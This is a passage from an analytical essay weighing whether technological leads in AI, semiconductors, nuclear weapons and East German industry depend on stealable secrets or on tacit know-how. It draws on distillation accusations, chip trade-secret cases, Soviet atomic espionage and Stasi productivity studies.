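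Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind these claims. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, also benefits from the claims because it can use them to explain China's progress without conceding that the controls have failed. DeepSeek had denied an earlier accusation that it copied OpenAI. China's commerce ministry, responding to the sanctions over Ding, said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, the Associated Press reported. Distillation doesn't require stolen secrets, so the ministry's statement doesn't address that complaint.

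Whether 16 million exchanges is a lot depends on how they are used. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion used in DeepSeek-V3's main training run. But developers need far less data to improve a model after that run. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like R1. Compared with those 800,000 examples, MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times as large and DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth as large.

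DeepSeek's paper on R1 directly compares distillation with learning by trial and error, using the same 32-billion-parameter base model for both. The model scored 47.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on worked answers produced with R1, fairly close to R1's own 79.8%.

Distillation is a problem for both views of what makes a lead last. The people who trained R1 needed a good method and the skill to make it work, but someone distilling R1 gets much of the benefit without having either.

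An earlier study had much less success with imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But more careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without most of its knowledge, and had hardly improved at tasks the copied answers didn't cover.

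The two results can be reconciled. DeepSeek's examples set out the reasoning in full, and the base model it used already knew a good deal of mathematics. Gudibande and colleagues used weaker base models and tested them on a wide range of tasks. Distillation seems to work well when it teaches a capable model to make better use of what it has learned, and badly when it has to supply missing knowledge. As in the transfers inside companies that Szulanski studied, what the recipient already knows matters a great deal. The three accused companies have strong models and good engineers, so they are well placed to benefit from distillation.

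Companies can't distill a model they have no access to, and OpenAI withholds some of the most useful material by showing users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Distillation also gives them little help with running a large cluster or choosing the next experiment, and they have to repeat it whenever the leader releases something better. A company that relied entirely on distillation would stay behind, although perhaps by only a few months.

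### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Google caught Ding largely because he drew attention to himself with a presentation in Beijing. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case without knowing about the other uploads. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about the presentation. If he had quietly given the files to an established company and resigned, Google might never have found out.

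Thieves who work for a competent company or an intelligence agency don't publicize what they do, so the public is most likely to learn of thefts by careless people with few resources. Such people would gain little even if AI leads did rest on a few stealable secrets.

The lack of a publicly known success is only slight evidence that stolen AI secrets are hard to use. Suppose there have been 20 well-run thefts by capable rivals and 10 clumsy ones by people like Ding. If victims discover one in 20 of the well-run thefts and eight in 10 of the clumsy ones, the public will hear of nine cases, and eight of them will be clumsy failures. The public would hear of the same nine cases whether all of the capable rivals had gained something or none had.

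A successful theft could pass for independent discovery, and a failed attempt by a capable thief is just as hard to detect. A laboratory that spent six months trying to make a stolen method work and then gave up would have no finished model for outsiders to examine and good reason to keep quiet. Such failures would be the best evidence for the know-how view, so the public record may understate the case for that view as well as the case for stealable secrets.

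Only a company's internal records could settle what it gained from a theft, just as only DeepSeek's could settle how it built R1. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but xAI's suit against OpenAI ended before a trial, and Ding's startup had done too little work for its records to reveal much.

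## What rivals made of stolen semiconductor technology

Chipmakers have been suing one another over stolen methods for more than twenty years. Specialists can buy a rival's chip, cut it open and estimate how far behind its maker is. Nobody can do that for Linwei Ding's startup, or for whatever OpenAI may have learned from xAI's former staff.

Chipmaking also involves both written secrets and know-how. A memory factory builds up and etches thin layers on a silicon disk called a wafer. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* describes one Samsung recipe that lists roughly 600 steps, with the temperature and equipment pressure for each.

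A factory with the right recipe will still produce many defective chips at first. Chipmakers call the share of working chips the yield. If a chip has to get through 600 steps and each one succeeds 99.9% of the time, the yield is 55%. At 99.99%, it is 94%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they aren't. A layer slightly too thick may do no harm until a much later step cuts through it. Engineers therefore have to tune the steps together on their own machines, unless they can copy a factory their company already owns, as Intel does under its Copy Exactly rule.

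Yield is therefore a fairly direct measure of know-how, although better machines raise it too. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. When it began making DDR5, the current standard for DRAM, about half of the chips worked. The yield later rose to about 80%, according to AleksandarK's *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips*. Each working chip costs 1.6 times as much at 50% yield as at 80%, so even a company with perfect instructions can lose a lot of money while it learns.

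### TSMC, SMIC and Liang Mong-song

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, has sued its Chinese rival SMIC twice. Its evidence in the first case included emails in which SMIC's chief operating officer, a former TSMC employee, asked someone still at TSMC for process recipes and training manuals. SMIC settled in February 2005 for $175 million, according to SemiWiki. TSMC sued again in 2006, claiming that the copying had continued. LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* quotes its complaint that SMIC had copied documents "typographical error for typographical error". TSMC said that SMIC used them for chips at 130 nanometers and below. (The industry names each generation of chips by a length in nanometers, and smaller numbers are newer.)

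In November 2009 a California jury agreed with TSMC on 61 of 65 items (Liu, *TSMC Wins Case on Chinese Rival SMIC in U.S. Court*, 2009). A week later SMIC agreed to pay TSMC another $200 million in cash and issue it shares (*China chip maker to pay $200 mln to settle TSMC claims*, 2009).

SMIC's theft from TSMC is among the best-proven thefts of industrial methods, yet SMIC stayed well behind. TSMC and Samsung both began mass-producing FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that wastes less power, in 2015. Lien and Shen report in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that SMIC was still trying to mass-produce them in October 2017 and had just hired the engineer Liang Mong-song to help. For more than a decade by then, SMIC had had TSMC's documents, former TSMC staff, and machines from the same foreign suppliers as other chipmakers.

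Liang was a senior research director at TSMC before he joined Samsung. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business* reported that the courts relied on an expert comparison of the two companies' manufacturing. An account reposted by valueinvesting2 lists seven areas where the companies' manufacturing processes had become nearly identical. One silicon-germanium part in Samsung's 28-nanometer chips was diamond-shaped like TSMC's, while IBM's version was U-shaped.

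Samsung later overtook TSMC at 14 nanometers. Samsung already had skilled engineers, modern factories and plenty of money, so its case is much like a leak from one frontier AI laboratory to another. The case is the chip industry's best evidence that one person's knowledge can move a strong company ahead. The similarities between the two companies' methods show where some of Samsung's probably came from, but not how long Samsung would have taken to find equally good ones itself.

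Liang had a weaker company to work with at SMIC, but it began making 14-nanometer FinFETs in late 2019 and 7-nanometer chips by 2022, each about four years after TSMC did. SMIC's shares fell almost 10% in December 2020 after reports that he had resigned (Fortune, *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning*, 2020), but he stayed. No court has found that he brought anyone's secrets to SMIC, and an engineer with his experience would have been valuable without them.

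The gap has widened since then. TSMC and Samsung are now moving to 2 nanometers, while most of China's most advanced production is still at around 7, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. TSMC was making 7-nanometer chips in 2018, so SMIC is about eight years behind by that measure. The main reason is probably a lack of equipment rather than missing know-how. The United States has kept China from buying extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and come only from the Dutch company ASML. SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with older machines, which costs more and works less well.

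SMIC's history partly separates the causes. The copied documents and purchased machines didn't get the company close to TSMC. It made its fastest progress after it hired Liang, and it fell back when it couldn't buy the next generation of machines. But government money was important throughout, and SMIC had more of it by the time Liang arrived, so his hiring can't explain all of the progress.

### Micron's designs and Fujian Jinhua

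In December 2017 the American memory maker Micron sued Taiwan's United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and the Chinese state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua. Micron claimed that its DRAM secrets had gone to UMC, which was developing memory technology for Jinhua. American prosecutors charged both companies in 2018.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but Jinhua went to trial and Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it in February 2024. She found that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets*. The outcomes are compatible, because UMC could have held stolen secrets without Jinhua taking part in the theft.

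Jinhua had been in trouble for years before the acquittal. In 2018 the US government also put it on a list of firms that can't buy American components, software or technology, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. Memory factories depend heavily on American machines and the engineers who maintain them, and Jinhua never became a significant producer. It is now so obscure that VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* calls CXMT China's first and only DRAM company.

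Jinhua's failure shows very little about whether stolen designs are useful, because the company lost its suppliers before it had much chance to use anything UMC gave it. Comparing it with CXMT is more informative. Both companies started in 2016 with local government money, aimed to make DRAM, and turned to experienced foreigners for help. CXMT kept its access to American machines for several more years and is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker in the world. The two companies differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that access to machines mattered at least as much as secrets.

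### CXMT and Samsung's recipe

CXMT is the strongest case for the view that a stolen secret can help create a major competitor. Korean prosecutors say the company had a written plan called Project Hefei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, the plan was for CXMT to get Samsung's process recipe within three months of starting up in June 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018.

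In September 2016 a Samsung engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied the recipe for 18-nanometer DRAM by hand onto 12 pages and took them out of the company, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Interpol has issued a notice for Park. Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing the process, TechSpot reports. Twelve pages is more than the single paragraph that Dean thinks would hold an AI company's most useful secrets, but it is still easy to carry.

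Park's notes would have meant little to a beginner. They recorded details such as gas flow ratios and photoresist settings, and the people who used them at CXMT had often worked at Samsung. Former Samsung staff ran both phases of CXMT's development and led the teams for eight key processes.

It's harder to say whether these people needed the notes. Prosecutors say CXMT first tried to make 18-nanometer chips from its engineers' experience alone and found that this wasn't enough, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung появился через пару месяцев после основания* (2026). But the attempt began in August 2016 and CXMT got the notes in September. Failing for a month without basic laboratory facilities shows very little about what the same engineers could have done in three years.

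The testimony of Jeon, a former Samsung employee who oversaw CXMT's investment in equipment, is better evidence. He said that in late 2016 David Wang, then CXMT's chief executive, ordered Korean employees to bring him all the Samsung recipes and equipment information they had, and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they didn't. If this is true, Wang didn't think his new employees' skill would be enough.

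Jeon had reasons to tell the court what it wanted to hear. He denied the charges throughout his first trial, confessed on appeal, and in October 2026 had his sentence cut from seven years to five, partly because he had testified in a related case. But his testimony isn't the only evidence. Another former Samsung employee, Kim, was sentenced to more than six years in April, and prosecutors say CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2%. That is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show how much time the copying saved. Other trials are still under way, and the details of Project Hefei remain the prosecution's account.

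CXMT also had help that nobody has called theft, much of it from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis article by Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), reports that CXMT's leaders have claimed to hold 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's documents, and that CXMT later licensed many of Qimonda's patents. CXMT also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies. He could tell its engineers which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to take a working memory cell from the laboratory to volume production.

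Wang and colleagues think that people, not documents, have moved CXMT from each generation to the next. This is plausible, because Qimonda's technology stopped at about 46 nanometers and Park's notes covered only the 18-nanometer process. But prosecutors allege a second leak, of technology from the Korean company SK hynix in 2020, so CXMT may have had more than one set of secrets.

Theft may have spared CXMT much of the research, but the company still needed money to build and equip its factories. Investment funds belonging to the city of Hefei paid for 80% of the project's first phase, and CXMT had run up losses of about 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025, its first profitable year. A private investor would probably have given up. Depreciation on CXMT's factories and equipment came to 24.7 billion yuan in 2025 alone, according to prospectus figures in Liao's *CXMT IPO*. At recent exchange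 rates, that is more than three times what Samsung spent on developing the stolen process.

### How far behind CXMT stayed

CXMT ran years behind the schedule in Project Hefei. It made its first DRAM in 2019, and prosecutors say it began mass-producing 10-nanometer-class chips, a family that includes the 18-nanometer process, in 2023. If they are right, CXMT took seven years to mass-produce a process that Samsung had developed in five. That comparison understates the recipe's value, because Samsung had decades of experience in memory when it started and CXMT had none.

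| Process | Samsung | CXMT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-nanometer | By 2016 | 2023 | About 7 years |
| 16-nanometer | Early 2021 | By early 2025 | About 4 years |
| CXMT's G5, similar to Samsung's 12-nanometer class | 2023 | September 2026 | About 3 years |

The gap in the first row may be too large, since TrendForce lists CXMT's older DDR4 memory at 19 nanometers, which is hardly different from 18. The second row relies on a comparison by the analysis firm TechInsights, reported by Tom's Hardware. Li, in DIGITIMES Asia, dates Samsung's and SK hynix's 16-nanometer memory to 2016, which would more than double the gap. Companies use the same nanometer number for rather different processes, so none of these figures is exact.

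Experts also disagree about how far China trails now. HeadTopics' *창신메모리 성장에 한국 반도체 주가 급락, 중국 반도체 굴기의 실체와 한계*, a Korean article, quotes one expert who puts Korea more than a generation ahead in advanced processes and another who thinks China's main production lines are at least three generations behind. The second warns against confusing a company's announcements with its volume, yield and costs. That warning is justified at least on costs, since Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more than its three larger rivals to make the same amount of DDR5 memory. They attribute its large recent profits mostly to a worldwide shortage.

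The gap looks more persistent in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI chip. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun puts Korea's lead there at about three years in *中 CXMT “차세대 서버용 D램 연내 출시”…K반도체 앞서나* (2026). HeadTopics relays a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's newest HBM chips work, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. Some of that difference must come from know-how. But CXMT also has to work without EUV machines, and since 2022 American rules have prevented foreign suppliers from selling or maintaining equipment in China for DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometers. TechPowerUp says sanctions have set the company back years. Export controls would have produced a gap anyway, so the remaining gap can't be used to judge how hard Samsung's methods are to copy.

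Theft very probably helped CXMT make DRAM sooner. The company's managers took large risks to get the recipe, they had staff who could understand it, and they went on to make the product. A reasonable guess is that the theft saved two or three years, because the notes would have spared CXMT a lot of trial and error, but it still had to build factories and slowly raise yields. One year or five wouldn't be surprising. The effect on CXMT's position today is probably smaller, since it has had to develop or acquire several later processes.

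CXMT now says it will sell server memory with a denser arrangement of memory cells by the end of 2026. According to Seoul Shinmun, the industry doesn't expect Samsung to use that design in production until 2028. Some in the Korean industry doubt that CXMT can get good yields, and the company may have timed the announcement to impress investors. If CXMT succeeds, it will have tuned much of the process itself, because no rival has a production line for this design that it could copy.

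### The EUV prototype

A lack of EUV machines has held back both SMIC and CXMT, so the Chinese government is trying to build one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The Reuters story, carried by Daily Sabah as *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025), says that former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. No court has ruled on whether they stole anything, and reverse-engineering a machine is often legal.

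ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and took nearly two decades to get from there to commercially available chips. The Shenzhen team aims to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Even 2030 would be only five years after the team's own prototype. If the team meets that date, hired engineers and the example of a working machine will have saved it more than a decade.

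Most outside experts doubt that it will. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on the German company Carl Zeiss for its extremely precise mirrors. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that China could plausibly demonstrate a machine but was unlikely to have one ready for mass production within ten years. He pointed out that Nikon and Canon dominated lithography for a long time and never mastered EUV. Both companies had money, documents, engineers and legal access to suppliers, so the obstacle was surely know-how.

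The Shenzhen engineers also used parts from second-hand ASML machines, and their optics are still well behind. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap comes from missing skill and how much from missing suppliers. A former ASML engineer may know exactly how a mirror has to perform but be unable to make one, and Zeiss can't sell him any.

The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai was starting to produce China's own immersion machines, which use an older kind of light, with about five planned for the year. It adds that Reuters' source said they were far from matching ASML's, and that the EUV prototype was still years from production. A few months later a separate startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says gives more than 15 watts. ASML's test machines used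 an 11-watt source in 2012, but the two companies measure power at different points, which makes the newer figure look better than it is by comparison. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that commercial use is three to five years away. The hired engineers have given China a prototype much sooner than most people expected, but it has not produced any chips so far.

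### How far the comparison reaches

Software is much easier to copy than a factory. Park's notes could include a gas ratio, but not the slight differences between two machines of the same model or the habits of the people who ran them. A stolen code repository is an exact copy, and the thief may be able to buy or rent chips to run it. The thief also discovers mistakes sooner, because a small training run may take a few hours, while a wafer spends two or three months in a memory factory.

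Chipmaking and AI are more alike in hardware than they first appear. Chipmakers also buy their machines, often from the same few suppliers as their rivals, and much of the know-how is built into those machines. CXMT didn't have to invent its etching tools, just as DeepSeek didn't have to invent its graphics chips. Chinese chipmakers have had the most trouble where they couldn't buy the machines, and a shortage of AI chips could similarly hold back a company that stole AI secrets.

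Chip recipes also stay useful for longer than AI secrets. CXMT could take until 2023 to mass-produce memory with methods from 2016 and still find plenty of customers. An AI company that stole the best language-modeling technique of 2016 and got it working by 2023 would have had an LSTM, a design that the Transformer had already replaced. An AI secret is worth stealing only if the thief can use it within months, which favors established rivals like Samsung over newcomers like CXMT.

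Training at a very large scale resembles chipmaking in that its parts must be tuned together, and a thief with different chips has to redo some of that tuning. SMIC and CXMT face a similar problem when they adapt their processes to older lithography machines. But a chip factory loses money unless it gets nearly every wafer right, month after month, while an AI developer needs only one good training run because it can copy the finished model. A laboratory that can afford five runs can therefore succeed even if four fail, but a factory with that failure rate will close.

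## What states gained from stolen technology

A government can pursue a stolen technology for decades at almost any price, while a chipmaker that steals a recipe eventually has to sell chips at a profit. Lack of money is therefore less likely to explain a government's failures. Some state espionage is also unusually well documented, because archives in Moscow and East Berlin opened after the Cold War.

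### The Soviet atomic bomb

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs drove from Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory in New Mexico, to Santa Fe and handed a package to a courier for Soviet intelligence. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), it contained Fuchs's attempt at a comprehensive description, with a detailed diagram, of the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki two months later. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also worked at Los Alamos, passed on parts of the same design, so the Soviets could compare several accounts.

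The most valuable part of the stolen information could be told in one sentence. Los Alamos had planned to set off its plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, but found that this wouldn't work and had to invent implosion, in which explosives crush a hollow sphere of plutonium from all sides. A rival who knew this could skip the method that failed.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, read the stolen reports, but most of his colleagues didn't know they existed. He had the physicists rederive many of the results. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, feared that the Americans had planted false information, and a mistake in the design could have wasted the country's entire stock of plutonium. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Two years later it tested a lighter, more powerful bomb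 of its own design.

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years on the atomic bomb, a modest gain. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that the Soviets still had to build a whole nuclear industry to use the stolen plans. This took four years, slightly longer than the American project.

The Soviet program was short of uranium at first. In 1945 Soviet teams searching occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov reportedly said it brought his first reactor forward by a year. If he was right, one lucky find saved about as much time as all the espionage did by the lower estimate. The first reactor started in December 1946, and a much larger one for making plutonium started in 1948. The program did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until 1949.

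A country needs both a design and fissile material to test a bomb. Suppose the material takes four years, while the design takes five years without espionage and two with it. Espionage then cuts three years from the design work but brings the test forward by only one, because the designers have to wait for the material. The real saving was more complicated, since the spies also sent information about reactors and uranium enrichment. A developer with stolen AI techniques but too few chips would similarly have to wait for more chips.

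### Bomb programs that had documents or help

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of bomb programs and designers' recollections to argue that building a bomb depends on skills nobody has fully written down. If all the designers retired without training successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology.

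Physicists at first underestimated the work needed to build the bomb. The two sociologists recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to do engineering the physicists hadn't expected.

Dennis, who relies partly on MacKenzie and Spinardi's research, says American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, only about 50 people in the United States were that skilled. Between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests served mainly to check whether the designers' computer programs predicted explosions correctly, and designers were often happy with a prediction within 25% of the result.

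If skill matters this much, programs that had documents should still have struggled. Dennis describes several that did.

| Program | What it had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Documents from Fuchs and others | Tested a bomb after four years |
| Britain | Fuchs himself, and others who had worked at Los Alamos | Developed a slightly different design, tested in 1952 |
| Livermore, a second American laboratory | All of Los Alamos's written knowledge | Its first two tests failed |
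| Pakistan | Reportedly, Chinese blueprints and enriched uranium for two bombs | Still had to learn how to build one |
| Libya | A promise of a complete production system | Never built a bomb |

These cases support the know-how view less than they seem to. Britain had people with direct experience and the Soviet Union had mostly documents, yet Britain took more than five years to build a bomb after deciding to in 1947. The Soviet government gave its project far more money and labor, which evidently mattered more than having Fuchs in person. Livermore's designers failed partly because they wanted weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos and tried new materials and methods. Their failures show how hard it is to design a new bomb, which a thief with a proven design isn't trying to do.

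Dennis thinks the Chinese gift did little to speed up Pakistan's program, but he gives no estimate of how long Pakistan would have taken without it. Pakistan also learned about enriching uranium from A.Q. Khan, who had worked for the European enrichment company Urenco. That knowledge helped with the step that usually takes longest, and Khan could explain it himself. Libya later turned to Khan too, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used the equipment Khan offered, at least without depending on him for every skill involved.

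Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't stop a determined country but makes its program fail more often, cost more and take longer. The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink over time. When biologists began using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Nobody sells a comparable machine for making bombs, so would-be thieves of bomb technology have had less help of this kind.

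### The graphite measurement

Aschenbrenner's favorite historical example is a much smaller secret, a single measurement. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but reluctantly agreed.

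Early the next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no published American result to check his against, so they chose heavy water, which was scarce. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that this mistake "ultimately doomed" the German bomb.

Historians have good reasons to doubt that Germany chose heavy water simply because nobody had corrected Bothe. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle soon pointed out that impurities in the graphite, such as boron, could explain a bad result. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), reports that army officials considered sufficiently pure graphite too expensive when they could get heavy water from occupied Norway.

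Heavy water was also workable, and the United States had a heavy-water reactor running in 1944. Germany struggled to get enough of it, especially after saboteurs and bombers attacked the Norwegian plant in 1943.

More important, Germany never tried to build a bomb on the American scale. Dennis says it decided against this around October 1941, while Walker puts the army's decision in early 1942. Dennis writes that "only one party was actually running" in what the Americans thought was a race. Even with Fermi's number, Germany would have lacked the huge factories it needed to make plutonium or enrich uranium.

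Aschenbrenner could reply that officials gave up on a bomb because it looked too far off, and that a working graphite reactor in 1942 might have changed their minds. That is possible, but by then Germany was fighting the Soviet Union and the United States and lacked the labor and material for its existing weapons.

The Soviet project had a similar problem with graphite. The first batches from Soviet industry absorbed too many neutrons, but Kurchatov knew from intelligence that the Americans were working on graphite reactors, so he had reason to blame the batches and get a factory to purify them. A stolen result can therefore be valuable even to scientists who can measure the same thing themselves, because they can use it to judge whether to trust a failure. An AI developer whose experiment fails might gain as much from hearing that the method works elsewhere, though it would still have to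 find out what went wrong.

### Two decades of East German espionage

The best quantitative evidence that states gain from stolen technology comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, ran thousands of informants in the West. Glitz and Meyersson estimate in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) that without this espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

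Glitz and Meyersson's data come from a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. A 2017 version of their study describes 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344. Stasi staff had labeled each item with keywords, and the two economists used these to assign most of the items to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the assigned items concerned computers and electronics.

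They then asked whether an industry caught up faster after the Stasi had received more information about it. In simplified form, their equation is

change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (S/Y) + other factors

Here W and E are West and East German productivity, S is the number of items received over three years, and Y is the industry's output in East Germany in millions of euros. The change covers the following three years. The other factors include the existing gap, the difference in patent applications, and anything specific to each industry and year.

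The estimate of ρ is −0.049, so an industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) closed the gap by about 7 percentage points more over three years. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) puts the published version's figure at 7.3 points.

The Stasi might have spied most on industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the variation from informants already active in 1970, whose positions couldn't reflect later plans. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. These checks gave larger effects, −0.066 and −0.121, though the differences from the original estimate of −0.049 could be due to chance. The Stasi's information generally didn't predict how 18 other developed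 countries did relative to West Germany, as expected, since the Stasi didn't share it with them.

This evidence is much stronger than any that exists about stolen AI secrets. Its main weaknesses are that it covers few industries and that productivity is hard to measure in an economy where the state set prices. The result also depends considerably on the details of the analysis, since the 2017 version put the overall effect at about half the published figure.

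In that version, West Germany was still 2.9 times as productive as East Germany in 1989, after two decades of espionage, and would have been 3.1 times as productive without it. On the same base, the published estimate implies a ratio of 3.3 without espionage. East German productivity was growing at about 1.5% a year, so the gain was worth roughly four to nine years of growth. The Stasi's foreign branch seems to have achieved this on an operating budget of tens of millions of marks a year. Glitz and Meyersson estimate the benefit in 1988 alone at around 7.3 billion West German marks.

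### A few good items, and engineers who could use them

The Stasi's own ratings give some support to the view that leads rest on a few secrets. Its evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they graded as "very valuable", and Glitz and Meyersson find that these items produced most of the benefit. They estimate that one such item helped about 70 times as much as an average item. But items with the next-highest rating had no clear effect, and some that the evaluators thought poor seem to have helped.

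Differences between industries support the know-how view. The estimated effect was −0.388 in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West, and only −0.032, not clearly different from zero, where it was furthest behind. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use stolen methods. A few secrets may therefore have been very valuable, but mainly to people who already had most of the knowledge they needed.

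Stolen knowledge also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 version's simulation of East Germany without espionage, additional domestic research makes up for about a quarter of the lost productivity. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though, and a company might avoid applying for a patent on something its government had stolen.

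The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the program a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, and because the money spent on stealing technology could have gone into developing it. Glitz and Meyersson agree that domestic research suffered, but their estimates imply that East Germany gained overall. Macrakis may still be right about East Germany's ability to invent things itself, which Glitz and Meyersson's measure of productivity would reflect only slowly.

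Electronics received the most stolen information, but its results were among the most discouraging. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the state company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Between May and September 1988, informants delivered a sample and information on how to make it. Zeiss produced prototypes that year but never made the chip in large numbers. In electronics as a whole, West Germany's advantage over East Germany grew from 4.8 times in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, though Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage.

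### Why modern weapons may be harder to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century. A modern weapon has far more parts, and they affect one another in ways that engineers often discover only by building and testing it. The knowledge needed to build one is spread across many specialists and suppliers, and much of it applies to only one kind of weapon. Gilli and Gilli think these obstacles outweigh the help that followers get from global trade and computer hacking.

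Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, which made existing battleships obsolete, and Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909. German industry already made good steel, guns and engines, and it could apply those skills to the new design. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, even though its hackers had stolen data on American military aircraft. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service around 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and at first used Russian engines because Chinese ones weren't good enough.

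The comparison is imperfect because Germany in 1906 was Britain's industrial equal, while China began its stealth program far behind the United States. China's slower progress may owe as much to that starting point as to the complexity of the aircraft. Matching the F-22 may also be the wrong test, since China wanted an aircraft for its own purposes. By most outside estimates, it has now built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, and a worse copy can still change a military balance if it is available in large numbers.

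A 12-year gap also doesn't show that theft failed, because nobody knows how long China would have taken without the stolen data. Gilli and Gilli make a good case that a thief can't quickly turn files into an equally good aircraft, but they can't say whether the files saved China one year or ten.

Their argument applies better to AI methods than to finished models, because a thief who copies a model's weights already has the product, whereas one who steals the plans for a stealth fighter is still far from having an aircraft.

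### What the successful thieves had

States gained most from stolen technology when they had skilled people to receive the information, a fixed goal, and informants who kept reporting, and when the technology didn't change too fast. The cases differ in how many of these advantages the state had.

| Case | Skilled recipients | Fixed goal | Continuing access | Slow-changing technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
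| Soviet bomb | Yes | Yes, a proven design | Yes | Yes | One to two years saved |
| East German industries near the West's level | Yes | Often | Yes | In some industries | Clear gains |
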